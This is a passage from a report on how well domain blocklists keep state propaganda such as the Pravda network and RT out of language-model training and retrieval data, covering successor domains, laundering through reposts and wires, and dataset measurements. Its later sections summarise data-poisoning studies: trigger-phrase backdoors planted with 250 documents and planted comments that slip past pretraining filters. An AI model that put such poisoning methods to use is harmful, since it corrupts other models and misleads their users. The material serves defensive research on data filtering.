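In this example, waiting longer than a month brings no further gain because nobody ever finds the remaining share. *T* depends on the date of the list, so a developer who filters a two-year-old crawl with a list saved on the day of the crawl gets the result in the first row. Developers therefore have good reason to download the list again just before filtering.

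A delay of 30 days is possible, since EDMO published its findings about the March 2024 sites on 24 April, 29 to 35 days after they went live. Other sets took far longer. Four of the five Western portals had existed for 233 days when VIGINUM's report came out, and DFRLab described the Ukrainian city sites of August 2024 after 205 days. EDMO found that the operators had registered nearly all of the Pravda domains for one year. If *L* is 365 days, a delay of 30 days leaves 8% of active domains unlisted, 205 days leaves 56%, and 233 days leaves 64%. These delays are measured to publication, so a compiler who searches for new domains independently could be faster.

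### How investigators find successors

A redirect from a listed site is among the strongest signs that another site is linked to it, because only someone who controls the old domain can set it up. DFRLab used scans of old Pravda addresses to show where they redirected. A redirect to a listed site is much weaker evidence, since anyone can buy a domain and point it at rt.com.

Registration records can name the owner, as they did for swentr.site. When the owner's name is hidden, creation times can still help link related domains. In VIGINUM's list, 16 of the domains for Ukrainian cities have creation times within two seconds of each other on 3 April 2022. Four of the five Western portals have exactly the same creation time.

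Investigators can find more sites through the servers that host them. VIGINUM found that the portals for Ukrainian cities had IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) in one narrow range. Its analysts requested pravda-fr.com from each of the 255 addresses in that range, and one returned the site. They then used the Western portals' addresses to find the 147 older portals.

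IP addresses recorded in one investigation can also help find later domains. VIGINUM's February 2024 report listed three IP addresses for the Ukrainian city portals, and the 21 new city domains that DFRLab dates to 3 August 2024 were on one of them. Anyone monitoring that address could have found the new domains almost immediately, instead of waiting more than six months for DFRLab's report.

Shared IP addresses can also be misleading. Several of the other 2024 domains used addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between visitors and the servers of many unrelated sites. Two sites behind the same Cloudflare address may therefore be unrelated, and blocking that address could remove every site behind it.

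Pages can also contain clues that sites share an operator. Website owners who run Google's advertisements or visitor statistics put an account code in their pages. DFRLab found one advertising code on 14 news sites and on the site of TigerWeb, the Crimean firm behind the network. A shared code is strong evidence when the sites have different content, but someone who copies a whole page may copy its code too. VIGINUM found the letters "ZOV" in the same part of the source code on all 41 city portals, along with an identical site icon. A shared template is weaker evidence, because anyone can install a ready-made design such as ColorMag, the WordPress theme that one of the Pravda sites uses.

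The operators' pages contain tags that tell search engines where to find versions in other languages. These tags partially list the operators' sites, and DFRLab used them to map which sites belong together. CheckFirst and DFRLab also found that the old and new sites request their articles through an identical internal interface, which suggests that the same developers built them.

The Information Laundromat, a free tool built by Schafer and colleagues, automates part of this work by searching for copies of a text and comparing technical details across websites. According to its guidance, the tool produces false matches and misses real ones, so users should not rely on automated matches alone. A sensible rule would be to list a domain on one strong sign, such as a redirect from a listed site to a page with the same material, but require at least two independent signs when each is weak.

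#### Predicting reliability from shared links

Another approach is to examine which sites people share together. Keßler and colleagues tested it in August 2026 on links from 24,658 English-language Telegram chats. They took 6,106 news domains with existing credibility ratings and connected two domains if they appeared in the same chats more often than expected by chance. Unreliable domains tended to be connected to other unreliable ones, but only moderately, with a correlation of 0.22.

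The researchers then trained graph neural networks, which combine information about each domain and its neighbours in the network, to classify domains as unreliable, questionable or reliable. They tested the models on 1,222 domains whose ratings they had withheld from training.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Unreliable domains found, of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Page text, sharing patterns and network | 63% | 101 |
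| Page text and sharing patterns | 55% | not given here |
| Sharing patterns and network | 53% | 42 |
| Sharing patterns | 47% | 0 |

The network improved accuracy both with and without page text. But even the best model misclassified about 450 of the 1,222 domains and missed 70 of the 171 unreliable ones. Without page text, it missed three quarters of the unreliable domains, and its overall accuracy was 53%, not much better than the 45% it would have achieved by calling every domain "questionable".

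These error rates are too high for adding domains to a blocklist automatically, though the predictions could help a reviewer decide where to look first. The study also did not test whether the method recognises a renamed site. All of its domains already had ratings, and about 95% of the Telegram activity dated from 2017 to 2023. A newly registered successor has hardly any sharing history, so the method has the least data when the site first appears. A better test would train the model on domains known before a certain date and measure how soon it flagged the ones that investigators identified later.

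### Lithuania's fast blocking

Even after someone finds a new domain, approving the entry and distributing it to everyone who uses the list adds further delay. TorrentFreak's *Lithuania Pitches Pirate Site Blocking as Defense Against “Hybrid Warfare”* describes how Lithuania's media regulator, LRTK, shortens this delay. When LRTK identifies a new pirate site, or a mirror of one it has already blocked, its system sends an instruction to every internet provider in the country, and the block takes effect within twenty minutes. LRTK has blocked more than 400 domains and 7,000 IP addresses in recent years.

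The twenty minutes start when LRTK identifies the site, so they exclude the time a mirror operates before anyone notices it. If finding a domain takes 30 days and distributing the entry takes another 15, automation like Lithuania's cuts *D* from 45 days to about 30. With *L* = 180, the unlisted share falls from 25% to 17%. To reduce it much further, compilers have to find domains faster, for example by monitoring known servers and redirects every day.

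Filmai, one of the blocked pirate sites, is still among the 100 most visited sites in Lithuania. People can get around an internet provider's block with a VPN, which routes their connection through another country. This workaround does not apply to a filter on training data or search results, because the developer controls which pages the model receives.

A blocklist that is updated quickly can still be a poor one to copy. In December 2025 NLconnect, a Dutch association of internet providers, combined the lists of five national regulators to help its members enforce the EU's ban on Russian media. The combined list had 797 domains. Customers of one provider lost access to ShareChat, a large Indian social network, and to the video site Odysee. Most of the unexpected blocks came from Lithuania's list, which TorrentFreak reports was based partly on a broader national law against television content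 with Russian financing. NLconnect dropped that list, leaving 335 domains. An automated feed would have spread those entries to every user within minutes, so a developer who subscribes to one should check which law or criterion each entry is based on before applying it.

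## Copies and citations on sites that are not on the list

When the operators of a listed site move to a new domain, a developer who finds that domain can block it without losing anything useful. Copies on independent sites are harder to deal with, because blocking one of these sites also removes everything else it publishes. Schafer and colleagues found an RT article on the blog of a Christian ministry in Lubbock, Texas, among posts about scripture, abortion and candlemaking. The article blamed Western sanctions for a lack of aid after an earthquake in Syria, and seems to have ended up there by chance.

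Material is laundered when it passes from a distrusted source to sites that hide or soften its origin. Some people who copy RT may simply agree with it or want something to publish, although the word "laundering" suggests a scheme. Others credit RT openly, and Schafer and colleagues accept that these sites could compare themselves to the thousands of outlets that reprint the Associated Press. Whatever the motive, a dataset ends up with the same text from an unlisted address.

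### Routes past the list

Material from a listed source can reach other sites in several ways, and each calls for a different blocklist entry.

| Route | Example | Narrowest useful entry | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repost | RT articles on the San Francisco Telegraph, under that site's own byline | The site | Its other articles |
| Aggregator feed | RT articles on Shafaqna, a news service for Shia Muslims | The aggregator | Articles from other outlets |
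| Translation or rewriting | A machine-reworded RT article on a fake Little Rock news site | The site | Its local news |
| Press-release wire | Pro-Beijing articles on finance.azcentral.com | The subdomain | Share prices and ordinary press releases |
| User post | RT articles and links on Reddit | The community's path | Members' other posts |
| Citation | A link to a Pravda page in a Wikipedia article | The article's path | The article |

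Blocking an aggregator, a site that republishes material from many others, often removes less unique material than the site's size suggests. Shafaqna has more than 100 subdomains and carries articles from major Western outlets alongside those from RT and the Russian state agency TASS. If a crawl already includes those Western outlets, dropping Shafaqna mostly removes second copies of their articles.

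Press-release wires can put propaganda on a real newspaper's domain. *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* (Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that used the servers and paid promoters of a Chinese public relations firm. Its articles went out through two press-release services, Times Newswire and World Newswire, and appeared on at least 32 subdomains of American news outlets, including the *Arizona Republic* and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Nobody seems to have hacked the newspapers. The subdomains ran on the servers of FinancialContent, a supplier of news and share prices whose material sometimes appears without the newspaper's review.

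If the pipeline can match subdomains, an entry for finance.azcentral.com therefore blocks the campaign's articles without blocking the *Arizona Republic*'s journalism. The 32 subdomains were easy to find as a group because their records all pointed to the same address at financialcontent.com.

Times Newswire also supplied much of the content for the sites described in Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024). The operation, run from China, used at least 123 fake local news sites in 30 countries, which mixed disinformation with a much larger volume of commercial press releases. Because the sites belonged to the operation, a developer can block all of them and lose little besides advertising.

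Rewriting makes copies harder to recognise. On the fake Little Rock site, an RT article about Edward Snowden and Joe Biden had a slightly different headline and an author who almost certainly did not exist. Software had replaced words in the text, turning "classified materials" into "delicate supplies". Schafer and colleagues found the same version on a fake Albuquerque site under another invented name. Both sites belonged to a network of more than 150 that has since gone offline.

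Blocking specific paths can sometimes exclude much of the copied material in user posts. Schafer and colleagues found possible RT material in more than 60 Reddit communities, but two of them accounted for nearly half of the sightings. Two path entries would block those communities without affecting the rest of Reddit. Schafer and colleagues also found more than a hundred YouTube videos in which a synthetic voice read out RT articles. A text filter could recognise these only from a transcript.

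A false story can also start on an unlisted site. According to DFRLab, the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mainly covers entertainment, reported in early February 2026 that Ukraine's president had described the situation at the front as "catastrophic" in a phone call. The call probably never took place. Twenty Pravda websites and nine Telegram channels spread the story in at least ten languages. A blocklist that includes the Pravda network would filter out the copies on those twenty websites but not the original on Radio Prima's site.

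Real newspapers have carried such stories too. In October 2023 *The Nation*, a Nigerian news site, reported that Ukraine's first lady had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Researchers concluded that Russian influencers had made up the story, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*. A sensible blocklist would not exclude a national newspaper over one story.

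### How widely other sites copy RT

Schafer and colleagues tried to measure how much of this copying turns up in search results. They took 1,547 English-language articles that RT published in 2023: all 490 opinion pieces, 497 other articles with "Zelensky" in the headline and 560 with "NATO". They ran each one through the Information Laundromat twice, once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium. The tool searched Google, Bing, Yandex, DuckDuckGo, a news database and a plagiarism checker for similar pages.

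The searches returned more than 60,000 addresses on 3,600 domains, many of them unrelated to RT. The tool scored each page from 0% to 100% by how much text it shared with the original. Even an exact copy could score well below 100%, because the page's menus and sidebars also counted. The researchers therefore accepted fairly low scores, but required more links when the match was weaker.

| Domain's average score | Links needed to keep the domain |
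|---|---|
| 80% or more | 1 |
| 70% to just under 80% | 2 |
| 60% to just under 70% | 3 |
| Below 60% | Excluded |

The published list doesn't follow these rules exactly. For example, it includes facebook.com, which has an average of 59.4%. The rules left 391 domains, and the researchers removed five by hand because they matched only a short item about Finland joining NATO. They estimate that a closer review would remove at most 20 of the remaining 386.

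The American searches found 330 other domains with copies of RT's content, and the Belgian searches found 321, only 3% fewer. RT's own site usually came up in the American searches but was absent from the Belgian results, because the search engines were complying with EU sanctions. This comparison is close to a natural experiment on source blocklists.

About a quarter of the domains that turned up most often were social media, video or blogging platforms. Most of the others were aggregators and sites that repost articles, many of which named RT as the source. The rest included Iranian state media, conspiracy sites, a Hezbollah broadcaster and a men's interest site that runs RT's world news alongside content about grilling and cars.

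Several sites posed as local newspapers. One of them, the Irish Sun, belongs to the Big News Network, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates that runs hundreds of such sites. An earlier study for Britain's communications regulator, *Assessing the Risk of Foreign Influence in UK Search Results* (Schafer and Benzoni, 2023), found that this network was the largest source of RT content in British search results. It also found that people in Britain were four times as likely to come across RT's content on unaffiliated sites as on RT itself.

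Using the 386 domains as a blocklist would remove a lot of good text. They include Reddit, YouTube and Nasdaq's website, as well as the OECD's site on AI policy and Voice of America's African service, each with a single link. Schafer and colleagues warn against concluding that a domain reposts RT without checking it individually.

The true number of sites with copies is probably higher. The tool collected only the first 40 results from each search engine, so it missed sites that the engines rank low or leave out. It was also unlikely to find translations or heavily altered articles. The study covered only RT's English site, although RT's Spanish and Arabic services have much larger audiences on some social networks.

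The researchers say their methods cannot establish intent. Advertising income seems to explain only part of the copying, since a quick check of many of the sites found that fewer than half had any way of making money. Most of the sites also show no evidence of coordination with RT. A blocklist limited to sites that investigators have attributed to a state would therefore omit most of them.

### Blocking only the most prolific reposters

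The copies are concentrated enough for a short blocklist to help. The study's appendix gives about 4,200 links, and three sites, azerbaycan24.com, en.pressbee.net and thepressunited.com, account for about a third of them. The next seven bring the share to a little over half, but they include Reddit, Facebook and a web archive, which a developer can't block entirely without losing a lot of other content. These figures count how often each site appeared in the searches, not how much RT material it holds.

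Removing half of the copies removes far fewer than half of the articles. Suppose each article has *k* copies on different sites and a list removes a share *p* of all copies at random. The chance that an article loses every copy is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 1/2 and *k* = 3, this is 1/8, so seven out of eight articles would still have at least one copy. Three copies is realistic, since the study found about 4.7 links per opinion piece and 2.4 for each of the other articles.

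If a training pipeline deduplicates its data to one copy of each text, such a list removes only the one article in eight that has no copies left after filtering. Without deduplication, the list also halves how often the text appears in training, which should make memorisation less likely. In retrieval, a single remaining copy can supply a false answer if it ranks high in the results.

Whether to block a particular host depends on how much of it is unwanted. Suppose a developer considers one unwanted page as harmful as the loss of *w* wanted pages. Blocking a host with *N* pages, *u* of them unwanted, is worthwhile if:

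*u* × *w* > *N* − *u*, or equivalently *u*/*N* > 1/(1 + *w*)

With *w* = 9, the developer should block a host when more than 10% of its pages are unwanted. A local newspaper with 50,000 pages and 20 RT reposts is far below that, at 0.04%. Blocking it would make sense only if one unwanted page did more harm than losing 2,499 wanted ones. Reading a random sample of a hundred pages is usually enough to tell a host like this from one that should be blocked.

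Older evidence suggests that much copying stays among sites that a developer might want to block anyway. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) compared 713,000 articles that 194 news sources published between February and November 2018. It searched for nearly identical articles within five-day windows, then used an algorithm to group sources that copied from one another. About 78% of the copying took place within these groups. One group combined Russian state outlets with mostly American conspiracy sites, and only about 5% of the copying that involved this group was with the mainstream American and British groups.

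This finding is encouraging for source blocklists, but it probably overstates how much of the copying stays within groups. The algorithm groups sites that copy heavily from one another, so a high internal share is partly a result of the method. Horne and colleagues also left out small local news sites, where some of the laundering of RT's content took place.

Their data also show that a site's low credibility rating is a poor guide to what blocking it will remove. The Drudge Report, an aggregator in the right-wing group, published 2,038 of the 2,477 articles that group copied from the mainstream American group. Blocking it would remove many accurate articles, although most should still be available from the outlets that wrote them.

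### Pages that link to a listed site

A source blocklist misses both copies of a distrusted source and links to it when they appear on unlisted sites. A copy adds the source's own words to a dataset, and a filter that compares documents with known texts can find it. A page that links to the source contains its author's words, which may repeat the source's claim, refute it or use it for an undisputed date. Text matching won't find that page unless it also quotes the source at length.

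ISD found 919 sites outside the Pravda network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts examined one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English:

| How the page treats the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source, with nothing about its origin | 81% |
| Mentions its Russian origin but not the operation | 11% |
| Challenges it and identifies the operation | 3% |
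| Link appears only in a side area, such as the comments | 5% |

More than three quarters of the pages came from sites that mainly publish commentary, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* also linked to Pravda articles as if they were reliable. *The Washington Post* and *Newsweek* mentioned the articles' Russian origin but did not connect it to an influence operation. Blocking outlets like these over a few links would be unreasonable.

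ISD took one page per site, so the 81% doesn't describe all links to the network. The category also covers pages that relied on a Pravda article for something true without mentioning where the article came from, so the figure isn't the share of pages that contained a false claim.

Wikipedia has the same problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Many of the links went to crimea-news.com, one of the network's older portals.

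DFRLab is concerned because developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. It suggests that some of the linking was strategic, but the link counts can't show that. The Ukrainian pages included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin operation would be unlikely to want to promote. Some editors may just have needed a source for a local event and found a Pravda page. To judge the damage, someone would have to check the sentences that the links support.

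Most of the links to Pravda domains that researchers found in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to misleading posts, were there to correct false claims. DFRLab and CheckFirst examined 153 notes from late 2023 to early 2025 that mentioned Pravda domains. About 110 provided counterevidence, and about 45 explicitly mentioned Russian propaganda. A filter that dropped every page with a link to a listed site would delete most of these corrections, along with the 3% of pages in ISD's sample that exposed the operation. Such links are more useful for choosing pages for a person to review than for removing pages automatically.

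Links can also push Pravda pages up in search results, because search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page refutes the article. A retrieval blocklist removes a listed page however high it ranks, but it does not remove a newspaper article that has repeated the page's claims.

### NewsGuard's argument against source filtering

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that laundering makes it "impossible" to simply filter out the Pravda sites, because the operators keep adding domains. Even if a developer blocked every Pravda site, the same falsehoods would still be available from the sources the network copies.

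New domains are less of a problem than they were, since one entry now covers news-pravda.com and all its subdomains. A list that contains only Pravda sites misses the original sources, but a developer can list those too. According to DFRLab, the network's five largest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. All five are established outlets with known domains. The network also copies many Telegram channels. A public channel's web address contains its name, so a path entry can block one channel without blocking Telegram.

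Some propaganda still reaches chatbots directly from sites that are easy to list. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study by Demos, a British think tank. Demos asked five models about 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. All five models cited the group favourably in at least some answers.

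One blocklist entry would have stopped those citations. The questions came from the group's own articles, so the study can't show how much propaganda takes this direct route in general, and OpenAI said it had since retired the model tested. But the problem persisted in September 2026, when Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group.

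NewsGuard's audit gives a rough idea of how much a Pravda blocklist would miss. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and collected 450 answers. About 151 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to Pravda articles that contained it. Some of those 56 refuted the claim, so at most 37% of the false answers (56 of 151) had a visible Pravda source.

The other 95 or more answers may have relied on laundered copies, on the original outlets or on training data. Some may have used Pravda pages without citing them, since two of the chatbots don't cite sources. The audit therefore supports the view that blocking the Pravda sites is not enough, but it can't show that laundering was the reason.

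NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the argument that source filtering falls short, because besides its source ratings it sells a database of false claims, which developers can use to build a narrative filter. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the company hasn't abandoned source filtering. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that uses both products.

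In that test, the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of their answers to 30 prompts, and the system with both products repeated none. NewsGuard didn't report results for either product alone, so the ratings might account for most of the improvement or almost none of it. The tested claims were probably already in the database, which would have given the claim data an advantage. A fairer test would compare no filter, the ratings alone, the claim data alone and both together, using claims that aren't yet in the database but have already spread to unlisted sites.

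## What a blocklist removes from training data and what it leaves

A blocklist with millions of domains may remove only a fraction of a percent of a training dataset. *FLUX* reports that when its pipeline processed 10,000 Common Crawl files, the stage that checks domains against the UT1 blocklist removed 12,057 documents with 16.8 million tokens. Its table gives this as 0.26% of the total.

The table puts the initial input at 424.9 billion tokens, and 16.8 million is only 0.004% of that, not 0.26%. For 0.26% to be right, the total would have to be about 6.4 billion. The other URL stages imply a similar total, while the later stages use the full 424.9 billion, so the developers may have counted the URL stages on a small sample of the files. That would also explain much of another gap in the table, where the tokens that the later stages removed or kept add up to 9.5 billion less than the input.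 The percentages for the URL stages would account for about 6 billion of that gap, while the printed counts account for only 0.1 billion. The true share is therefore probably nearer 0.26% than 0.004%.

Filters that examine the text remove far more than blocklists do. *FLUX* had 71 billion tokens of English after setting aside documents in other languages, and its later stages removed almost half of those tokens. The repetition filter alone removed 27%.

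A low removal rate doesn't show that a blocklist misses a lot. Removing 0.26% of a dataset catches all the unwanted content if unwanted sites supply 0.26% of the data, but only a tenth of it if they supply 2.6%. It is also unclear how much of what *FLUX* removed was unwanted. Its main text describes a filter for adult sites, while its appendix describes rejecting any domain in any UT1 category, which would include categories not meant for blocking.

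### State media in web datasets

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much text a list of state media sites would remove. They found 1,183 web addresses for the outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over state and public media. They then extracted the pages on those sites from FineWeb, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2.

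The resulting collection, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. Many are repeats, because the FineWeb developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. Deduplicating across crawls would leave 58 million.

State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share is much higher in some smaller languages. The last column below is the product of the other two and shows how many pages a blocklist of only government-controlled outlets would remove.

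| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Blocking controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of a model's Uyghur training text, including football results and weather reports from which it could have learned the language. The same rule would hardly change the size of the English dataset.

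The rule's effect also depends on which edition of the ratings a developer uses. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from the independent group to the controlled one. The United States has no controlled pages in English under the 2024 ratings but about 9.2 million under the 2025 ratings, more than Russia's 8.3 million.

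The mix of state media can also change without any blocklist. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, because page counts fell several-fold for independent outlets but changed far less for controlled ones. Developers who respect these opt-outs therefore lose more pages from independent outlets such as the BBC than from controlled outlets such as RT.

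Because Li and colleagues searched by web address, their figures leave out copies on other sites. They used current addresses, so they may also have missed pages collected before an outlet changed its address.

### From the archive into a model

Pages in Common Crawl do not necessarily end up in a model. The roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages that DFRLab found by November 2025 equal about 0.002% of the 2 billion items in a single monthly release. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from them. It needed a large base model (one without chat training) and chose Llama 3.1 405B, but most Pravda articles are newer than that model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

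DFRLab therefore tested older material. The model completed RT's article about biological laboratories almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages during 2023. DFRLab concludes that a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it.

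Meta may have filtered out Reliable Russian News, but the test can't confirm that. Models are more likely to recite text they have seen many times. Common Crawl had archived the RT article at least 17 times, and other websites often copy RT. If each page from Reliable Russian News appeared only once or twice in the training data, the model could have picked up the site's claims without memorising its articles. So a developer who can't get a model to recite a blocked site still doesn't know whether the blocklist worked.

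How a website is built can affect what enters training data as much as any filter. Common Crawl saved the news pages of the Chinese Glassbridge network without their text, but the network's sites also carry paid press releases whose text the crawler can capture. The model completed one release, in which the state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War, and reproduced a company's phone number from another.

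Counts of propaganda in training data can be far too high if the list of domains used to find it includes ordinary newspapers. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and reported nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. About a third of all the matches were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. Slovakia and Ukraine both have large, long-established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, so many of the matches are probably their articles. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, so blocking these domains could remove about 36 other documents for each one in that class.

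Brandizzi also found the domains in 30 documents per million in the high-quality part of Nemotron, an NVIDIA dataset, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. Quality filtering may have failed, but one would also expect this difference if many of the documents came from real newspapers.

### Chinese state media, matched by text

Researchers have to search for the text itself to see what a source blocklist misses. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers looked for similar text in the 189.5 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset.

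The researchers' project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes how they split each document into runs of five words and scored how closely these matched the runs in the state articles, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They counted any document that scored at least 0.2 as a match. That threshold is low enough to include documents that copy only some passages, but people who checked matched pairs generally suspected copying.

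About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain. A blocklist of those domains would therefore leave about 2.7 million matching documents in the data. A more thorough search for news sites might raise the 12%, but most of the copies seem to be on sites that a list of state media would not include.

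Such a blocklist would also remove many pages that don't match. According to the project page, 1.65% of Chinese documents come from government domains. Matching documents from government and news domains together make up about 0.2% of all documents (12% of 1.64%). Even if all of these were on government sites, roughly seven out of eight government pages would contain no matching text. This is an approximation because the domain figures cover only three of the five collections in CulturaX.

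The other two collections contain about 48 million documents, a quarter of the Chinese total. They have no reliable web addresses, so a developer can't use a source blocklist on them. Checking an existing dataset for addresses before working on a list can avoid wasted effort.

Commercial models have probably trained on this material too. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX.

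#### What the articles do to a model

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such articles change a model's answers. They started with Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and further trained each copy on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text. They then gave each copy ordinary chat training in English. The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China and counted how often an answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's answer. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

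After 6,400 scripted articles, the rate was almost 80%. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the copy from the longest training run, which used 64,000 scripted articles, called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among other languages, it carried over most to Japanese, then Korean, which both share some characters with Chinese.

The other state-controlled news and the random web text also made answers more favourable, though by less, so removing every scripted article would probably not undo the whole effect of training on Chinese web text. The experiment may exaggerate the influence of a few thousand articles, because they came in one batch at the end of training. In ordinary pretraining, they would be scattered among billions of other documents.

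#### Comments on ordinary websites

Readers' comments can also bring unwanted text into a dataset from sites that nobody would block. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much could get through. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages, replaced those comments with short planted texts in their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for *Olmo 3*, which include a URL blocklist.

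Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the remaining filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the *Olmo 3* data. An attacker could reach that figure only by posting on every page with comments, and Graf and colleagues did not test how many real websites would stop the posts. A source blocklist is still a poor defence, because it would have to exclude every site that allows comments. Removing comments during text extraction would keep the rest of each page.

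### TildeOpen's second filter for Russian

*TildeOpen LLM* describes blocking domains under EU sanctions (including the Pravda network), domains restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and entries from public blacklists and the developers' own. When the developers examined the remaining Russian text, they still found strongly pro-Russian material and propaganda against Ukraine, which they tried to address. The paper doesn't report how much of this material they found.

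They then deleted the topic clusters on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They applied this step only to Russian because, they argue, Russian law suppresses one side of these subjects. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 restricts what anyone can publish about LGBT people. In the dataset's other languages, writers can publish competing views.

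This argument is stronger than one based on a general distrust of Russian websites. If censorship has shaped nearly everything written on a subject, judging individual sites won't restore the missing views. But these laws have less effect on Russian-language journalists outside Russia, whose articles the topic filter also removes. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances found in places like forums.

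Nobody knows whether the topic filter was worth the loss of data. The developers trained no comparison model without it and ran no tests for political bias, partly because such tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A modest first check would be to train two small models, one with the deleted clusters and one without, and test both in Russian and Latvian with questions about the war. If the filtered model answers poorly in Russian but well in Latvian, text in other languages hasn't made up for the deleted clusters.

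### Would 400 leftover pages matter?

Suppose a blocklist removes 99% of the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The remaining 400 could still matter, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of models.

Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

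If *N* unwanted documents are in the data and *n* are enough to do harm, the blocklist's coverage has to be greater than:

1 − *n*/*N*

To leave only 250 of 40,000 Pravda pages, a blocklist would have to remove 99.4% of them. For the 8.3 million English pages that Li and colleagues found from Russian state media, it would have to remove 99.997%. A source blocklist is unlikely to remove that much because so many copies are on other sites, so blocklists would be almost useless against propaganda if it worked like the trigger phrase.

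There are good reasons to doubt that the finding about 250 poisoned documents applies to news pages that a blocklist misses. A model learns what follows a made-up trigger phrase only from the poisoned documents, so nothing else in its data contradicts them. With a false story about Ukraine, the model also learns from many other texts about Ukraine, which could contradict the story. The 250 documents also all trained the model to give the same response, whereas 400 leftover news pages would probably cover many different stories.

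Souly and colleagues measured the effect before chat training and leave open whether it would survive that training. In a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also say that more complex behaviours may need more documents.

Even the figure of 400 is uncertain. *FLUX* kept 48% of its English documents after language identification. If Pravda pages passed its filters at that rate, about 190 would remain, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked. Copies on other sites would increase the total.

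### How belief grows with the number of documents

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They trained small models on data that included short texts praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

The promotional texts made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Going from the highest share to the lowest is equivalent to removing 99% of the texts with a filter. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference moved, compared with a model of the same size trained without the texts.

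| Share of tokens | Equivalent coverage | 65 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | +18.6 | +19.0 | +2.6 |
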